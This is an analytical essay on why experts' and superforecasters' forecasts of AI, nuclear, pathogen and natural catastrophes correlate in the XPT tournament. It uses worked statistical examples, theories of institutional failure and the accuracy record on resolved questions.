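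### Why a worldview questionnaire would not settle it

Even the direct test, which asks forecasters separately about institutions and resilience, would not settle whether worldview causes the correlation. The correlation could disappear among people who gave the same answers even if worldview were not the cause, or remain even if worldview explained all of it.

To begin with, no questionnaire measures a worldview perfectly. Take the one-factor model again, with worldview as the shared belief and equal variances, so that any two forecasts correlate at 0.5. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in worldview and the rest is noise. The squared correlation between the score and each forecast is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Holding the score fixed leaves a correlation of

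(0.5 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) = 0.23

even though worldview explains everything. With 169 participants, this would be statistically significant, and an incautious researcher would announce that another cause must be at work. Kahan's better scale, with a reliability of 0.84, would still leave 0.14. A researcher who knew the reliability could correct for it, but would need to be sure that the errors in the questionnaire really were random noise.

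Now suppose each forecast is the sum of worldview, response style and a remainder, all with equal variance. Two of the three parts are common to all of a person's forecasts, so the correlation starts at two-thirds. Controlling for a perfect measure of worldview would lower it only to 0.5, because response style would still account for half of the remaining variation. A researcher who found this leftover correlation would be right to say that something besides worldview links the forecasts, but a questionnaire that measured worldview poorly would leave a correlation that looked much the same.

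Response style can also affect answers to the questionnaire. Suppose worldview has no effect on anyone's forecasts, but people who give high probabilities also tend to tick the strongest option when asked whether society is fragile. If that habit accounts for 70% of the variation in questionnaire scores, controlling for those scores reduces the correlation between forecasts from 0.5 to 0.23, by the same arithmetic as before. The researcher would get identical results whether worldview explained the whole correlation or none of it.

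People may also come to distrust institutions because they already expect a catastrophe. Suppose their AI and nuclear forecasts both feed their distrust in this way, the two forecasts correlate at 0.5, and distrust correlates at 0.71 with each. Controlling for distrust would then remove the whole correlation between the forecasts, because 0.71 squared is about 0.5. The same would happen if distrust had caused both forecasts.

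Backward reasoning can also produce a correlation between forecasts that are otherwise unrelated. Suppose AI and nuclear forecasts are unrelated, and each contributes as much to a person's distrust of institutions as random noise does. Among people with the same level of distrust, the two forecasts will then correlate at −0.5, because someone who distrusts institutions but isn't worried about AI probably got her distrust from worrying about nuclear war.

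Better questionnaires would help with some of this. Researchers could ask about institutions months before asking for forecasts, and word half the statements so that agreeing with them expresses trust. They could also ask about particular institutions with a known record, such as aviation regulators, so that answers can be checked against that record.

An experiment would be more convincing. FRI could give randomly chosen forecasters a detailed account of how governments successfully handled a danger unrelated to AI, viruses or weapons, such as the damage to the ozone layer. If trust in institutions affects forecasts, readers should lower their forecasts for AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war but barely change their asteroid forecasts. If the asteroid forecasts fell just as far, the account probably changed readers' mood, or the way they use small numbers, more than their trust in institutions.

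## Does the correlation show that someone is biased?

Clancy thinks the correlation does show that someone is biased. Bias here means consistently erring in one direction, such as estimating every risk at twice its true level. If one person's forecasts for AI, viruses and asteroids are all high and another's are all low, he suspects that general pessimism or optimism partly explains the difference, and he thinks the pessimists are more likely to be wrong.

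He had a practical reason to decide whom to trust. His report weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it helps terrorists make new viruses. From the XPT forecasts Clancy derives a yearly risk of extinction from such viruses, and the biosecurity experts' figure is 143 times the superforecasters'. His argument about the correlation has five steps:

1. Some of the dangers have little to do with one another.
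2. Unbiased forecasts of unrelated dangers should not rise and fall together strongly.
3. In the XPT they did, even for AI and natural disasters.
4. So either the experts are too pessimistic in general or the superforecasters are too optimistic.
5. Pessimists are likely to take up the study of catastrophe. Optimists have no special reason to take up forecasting, and feedback would have corrected any general optimism among those who did.

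### Unbiased people can still disagree about everything

Clancy expects progress in AI to make bioweapons more dangerous, so he isn't surprised that forecasts of AI and engineered-virus catastrophes are correlated. His argument relies on forecasts of natural disasters, where the people most worried about AI gave forecasts fourteen times as high as those of the least worried.

For dangers that people create, the second step is the weak one. Two events can be unrelated, in that neither causes the other, and still both depend on something forecasters are unsure about. Suppose Priya thinks the world's institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are strong, she puts the risks of an AI catastrophe and a nuclear one at 1% each. If they are weak, she puts them at 9% and 3%. Her overall forecasts are the averages, 5% and 2%.

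She then reads an audit of how governments handled a series of chemical accidents. They did well, and she judges that result twice as likely if institutions are strong as if they are weak. Her odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, which makes the probability of strong institutions two-thirds. Her new forecasts are

AI: ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 9% = 3.7%

nuclear war: ⅔ × 1% + ⅓ × 3% = 1.7%

Both have fallen, although the audit covered neither AI nor missiles. Quentin starts from the same beliefs but happens to read an equally convincing account of a regulator's failure.

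| | Chance that institutions are strong | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before reading | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Priya, afterwards | 67% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Quentin, afterwards | 33% | 6.3% | 2.3% |

Quentin is now more worried than Priya about both dangers, and neither has made a mistake. In a crowd of people like them, who disagree only about institutions, forecasts of the two dangers would be perfectly correlated even though nobody was biased.

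However, reasonable beliefs about institutions can justify only so much disagreement. Whatever evidence about institutions Priya and Quentin see, her AI forecast can't fall below 1%, his can't rise above 9%, and their nuclear forecasts can't differ by more than a factor of three. The fourteenfold gap on natural disasters is too wide to justify with such beliefs, since institutions can do so little about asteroids and supervolcanoes. Clancy's evidence on natural disasters therefore points to an error, whether in temperament or in the handling of tiny numbers, but the correlation among AI, nuclear and biological forecasts doesn't by itself point to one.

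Clancy has also suggested a different shared belief, about how much theory can teach us without data. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he guessed that people differ on this, much as Rosenberg and colleagues found among their participants. He counts himself among those who won't change their views much until they see data, even when they can't find a flaw in an argument. Clancy said that nobody has good evidence on how much weight theory deserves, so this difference isn't obviously a bias on either side.

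### Who would be the biased ones?

Forecasts can be strongly correlated whether they are all too high, all too low, or on either side of the truth. Optimists show the same pattern, since someone who gives a very low probability of AI catastrophe tends to give very low probabilities for nuclear war and asteroids. Clancy recognises this, so he relies on the fifth step to choose between the two sides.

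The argument already has a problem at its fourth step. The fourteenfold gap is between people who worry about AI and people who don't, and each group could contain both experts and superforecasters. Hadshar gives the median superforecaster's forecast of a natural catastrophe by 2100 as 0.05%. That is five times the figure for the third of participants least worried about AI and about a third of the figure for the most worried, so the typical superforecaster was not at the optimistic end on this question. Experts and superforecasters also gave nearly the same median for extinction from natural causes. The gap on asteroids therefore doesn't show that the experts are biased, even if it shows that someone is.

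Clancy's point about who becomes an expert is still plausible. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 2%, and a third of people put it at 0.5%, a third at 2% and a third at 8%. If only those at 8% study the subject, the specialists' forecasts will be four times too high. But if the true risk were 8%, and people's opinions were spread in the same way around it, the specialists would say 32% and again be four times too high. Self-selection is therefore a reason to discount the experts' forecasts, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are right. Dividing the AI experts' 3% forecast for extinction by four gives 0.75%, which is still about twice the superforecasters' 0.38%.

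Years of study might also correct an overly gloomy first impression. In FRI's survey of nuclear specialists, more and less experienced experts did not give significantly different forecasts. Either experience had not made them less gloomy, or their first impressions were not far off.

The tournament selected people in other ways too. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. He also recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong and they preferred to do crossword puzzles. If those people were typical of the ones who stayed away, the experts in the XPT were less worried than experts in general, its superforecasters were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the real gap between the two groups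 is wider than the one FRI measured.

Superforecasters have had a lot of feedback, but mostly on events with a fair chance of happening within two years. That feedback can correct a habit such as expecting every peace talk to succeed, but it does little to help a forecaster tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 separate questions about rare disasters, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the true risk was 1% each time, and 90% if it was 0.1%. The result would therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5, and hardly anyone has answered a hundred such questions.

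### Should distrust of one institution extend to others?

The chemical accidents changed Priya's AI forecast because she assumed that institutions are strong or weak everywhere at once. Whether that assumption is sensible depends on why institutions fail.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis gives a general reason for distrust. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. According to the hypothesis, as quoted in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a forum summary of his paper, continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, according to *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, states cannot watch and intercept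 people closely enough to stop small groups from doing what almost everyone abhors. Global governance is also weak. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade, which is close to the XPT's threshold for catastrophe.

One of Bostrom's thought experiments is "easy nukes", a world in which ordinary people could build nuclear bombs from common materials. A government that couldn't stop them would also struggle to stop home-made viruses, or a dangerous AI system that anyone could run. Someone persuaded by Bostrom therefore has a good reason to raise several forecasts together. But real nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large factories, so the argument that small groups could cause mass destruction does much less to raise a forecast of nuclear war. The hypothesis also gives no date, so a forecaster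 could accept it in full and still expect no catastrophe before 2100.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody can foresee, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding more parts. Perrow's examples included nuclear power plants, military early-warning systems and genetic engineering, so someone who accepts his argument should worry about all three, and presumably about complex AI systems too. His theory is about accidents, so it mostly doesn't apply to someone releasing a virus on purpose.

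A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, disagreed. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do extremely dangerous work with very few disasters, and credited constant training, back-up systems and a rule that even junior staff can stop an operation. Their explanation, which became known as high-reliability theory, encourages optimism about any organisation that copies those habits. But a carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times and learns from small mistakes, and nobody can practise for the release of an engineered plague in the same way.

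In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fitted it better. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear that he took for an intruder climbing the fence, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. It had been circling there to check that the radar was still standing. If it had hit the station, commanders might have taken the silence for an attack.

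With Priya's numbers, the fact that none of these incidents led to war is only weak evidence for optimism. If the nuclear risk over 75 years is 1% with strong institutions and 3% with weak ones, 75 peaceful years were 99% likely with strong institutions and 97% likely with weak ones. Those peaceful years would raise her confidence in strong institutions only from 50% to 50.5% and lower her AI forecast only from 5% to 4.96%. A near miss that is twice as likely under weak institutions would change her estimates much more.

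The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the optimistic case about AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because companies and public bodies are slow to reorganise around a new tool. That would give regulators and safety engineers time to adapt, as they have with earlier technologies, and they recommend policies that build resilience. Their argument supports extending confidence from past technologies to AI only if AI spreads slowly. It gives no reason for optimism about nuclear war, in which leaders may have minutes to respond.

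These theories suggest four things that limit how far confidence or distrust should carry over from one danger to another.

| | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogen | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nine nuclear-armed states | Many laboratories, and perhaps individuals later | A few leading companies, but anyone with the hardware once a company publishes a model |
| Visibility | Satellites can see silos and test sites | Dangerous work can look like ordinary research | Large data centres are easy to see, copies of a model are not |
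| Time to react | Minutes after a launch | Days to months after the first cases | Anything from hours to decades, depending on whom one asks |
| Reversibility | Leaders can stand down their forces until someone launches | Nobody can recall a virus, though doctors may contain it | Operators can switch off a system they still control, but can't recall published copies |

If nine governments keep a treaty because satellites monitor them, that is weak evidence about whether thousands of laboratories will obey a rule that nobody can check. Distrust should carry over more easily from one risk to another when the same weakness matters for both. For example, if governments ignore scientists' warnings until people have died, the risks from pathogens and AI are both higher.

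If the audit had covered only nuclear institutions, and Priya thought there was a three-in-four chance that the institutions overseeing AI were of the same quality, the audit would still lower her nuclear forecast to 1.7%, but her AI forecast would fall only to 4.3%, instead of 3.7%. If she thought the quality of the two sets of institutions was unrelated, her AI forecast would stay at 5%. A reasonable person's forecasts should therefore be correlated, but not perfectly. Someone whose nuclear and AI forecasts always changed by the same proportion probably hadn't thought about how the institutions differ.

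### Who has been right so far?

If one side is biased, its forecasts should eventually prove less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 XPT questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

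Everyone underestimated AI, and superforecasters did so by more. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
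| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result was two to four times as likely on the experts' figures. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would get all four questions wrong. Multiplying the ratios, which gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, would therefore overstate the evidence.

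The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. That looks more like a general difference over how quickly the world changes than a difference in pessimism, since expecting cheap hydrogen is optimistic.

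The superforecasters' mistake about AI would explain only a little of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster's forecast of extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's from 2% to 6%. (The two questions defined extinction slightly differently.) With that assumption, the experts' forecast was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

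FRI also checked whether the people who did best on the 38 questions gave higher or lower forecasts of catastrophe. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of each long-run risk were all close to zero. This is unsurprising, because the most and least worried participants had disagreed little about the short run. Karger had expected an unclear result for this reason. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so people who disagree about which one they are on may give the same forecast for next year.

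Waiting longer won't do much to show whose forecasts are better if no catastrophe happens. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and the median expert put it at 0.35%. Reaching 2030 without one is therefore only 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure as on the experts'. Even reaching 2100 without one would favour the superforecasters' forecast for that date by a factor of just 1.11. Some other questions due in 2030 could be more informative, such as whether Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters thought this 1% likely and experts 9%. If he does say so, it will be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, though not for their view of how AI will affect us.

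Clancy finds support for the superforecasters in two earlier studies. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, academics and superforecasters were about equally good at guessing the effects of development programmes after two to nine years, but superforecasters gave better ranges. In a project that Gary Ackerman described in 2014, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The middle of their ranges implied 2.75 attacks and the bottom implied 1.23, but there was apparently only one. If attacks happen independently, exactly one attack is about twice as likely when the expected total is 1.23 as when it is 2.75. This is some evidence that the experts were too worried, about as strong as the evidence from Priya's audit.

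Some other successful forecasters are more worried about AI than the superforecasters are. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement listed some who stood out in a 2023 forecasting contest: the group Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and possibly the forecaster Peter Wildeford. All three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and such people often know one another.

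### Predicting what other people think

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The XPT relied instead on intersubjective accuracy, which is how well forecasters predict other people's answers. Clancy reports that the fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

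Clancy sees this as a reason to trust the lower numbers, since people who can predict their opponents' answers probably understand their opponents' arguments. The disagreement also seems to be smaller among the best scorers. The best-scoring experts' forecast was less than three times the best-scoring superforecasters', whereas the two groups' overall medians differed by a factor of six. The same is true of extinction from AI, where Hadshar gives 0.24% for the best-scoring experts, of whom there were only five, and 0.088% for the best-scoring superforecasters.

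Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run, but this may not mean that they understood others less well than the optimists did. People often assume that others think as they do, and that habit could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the typical forecast is 1% and everyone guesses that others agree with them. Someone at 0.1% misses by 0.9 percentage points, and someone at 10% misses by 9. The optimist looks ten times as perceptive if errors are measured in percentage points, but both guesses are off by a factor of ten and neither reflects any knowledge of what others think.

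Hadshar reports that superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well. The superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting one another's answers. That may only mean that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. A worried expert from outside that community could understand every argument and still wrongly guess what superforecasters would say.

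There is some evidence that people who predict others well are also more accurate about near-term events. If general forecasting skill explained both abilities and also led people to lower estimates of risk, the participants who did best on the 38 resolved questions should have been less worried, but they weren't. This doesn't rule the idea out, because 38 questions are a rough measure of skill. If skill correlated at 0.3 with short-run accuracy and at −0.3 with forecasts of catastrophe, accuracy and those forecasts would correlate at only −0.09, too weak to detect among 169 people.

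### One pessimist is not three warnings

When a respected expert gives high forecasts for AI, nuclear war and pandemics, it is tempting to count three separate reasons for alarm. But if all three come largely from one belief about institutions, they stand or fall together. A standard formula gives the number of independent judgements that *n* correlated ones are worth, where *r* is the correlation between them:

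*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

If *r* is 0.5, three forecasts give only as much information as 1.5 independent ones. This also applies to an optimist's three low forecasts if they all come from confidence in governments.

Averaging different people's forecasts is more useful, provided their errors are not too alike. On the resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants' median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Errors cancel less among people who share a worldview. If the errors of 30 AI specialists correlate at 0.3, their average is about as accurate as that of three people whose errors are independent, and adding another 30 similar specialists would barely improve it. Asking a few people with different worldviews would help more.

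The correlation also affects how much to trust each group. Clancy gives roughly a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right. Someone who applied those odds separately to AI, nuclear war and pathogens would conclude that the experts had only a 1 in 64 chance of being right about all three. If all three questions depend on whether a single belief about institutions is correct, the chance is 1 in 4, and it is much harder to dismiss the possibility that all three risks are as high as the experts think.

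Even a minority weight on the experts can largely determine the average. Clancy's yearly risk of extinction from engineered viruses is 0.00016% using the superforecasters' figures and 0.023% using the experts'. If the superforecasters, whom he considers more likely to be right, get three-quarters of the weight and the experts get one-quarter, the average is 0.0058%, about 36 times the superforecasters' figure.

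Another problem with averaging is that it encourages people to assume the truth must lie between the two groups' forecasts. Karger points out in the interview with Rodriguez that both groups could be too high or both too low. He recommends checking whether a decision would change if one used one group's forecasts instead of the other's. In Clancy's case, that depends on whether one counts extinction. Without extinction, each dollar spent on science yields about $68 of benefit using the superforecasters' figures and about $50 using the experts', so science is well worth funding either way. With extinction included, the experts' forecasts imply that faster science does more harm than good if humanity's future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. Using the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth more than 20,000 to 100,000 years of it.
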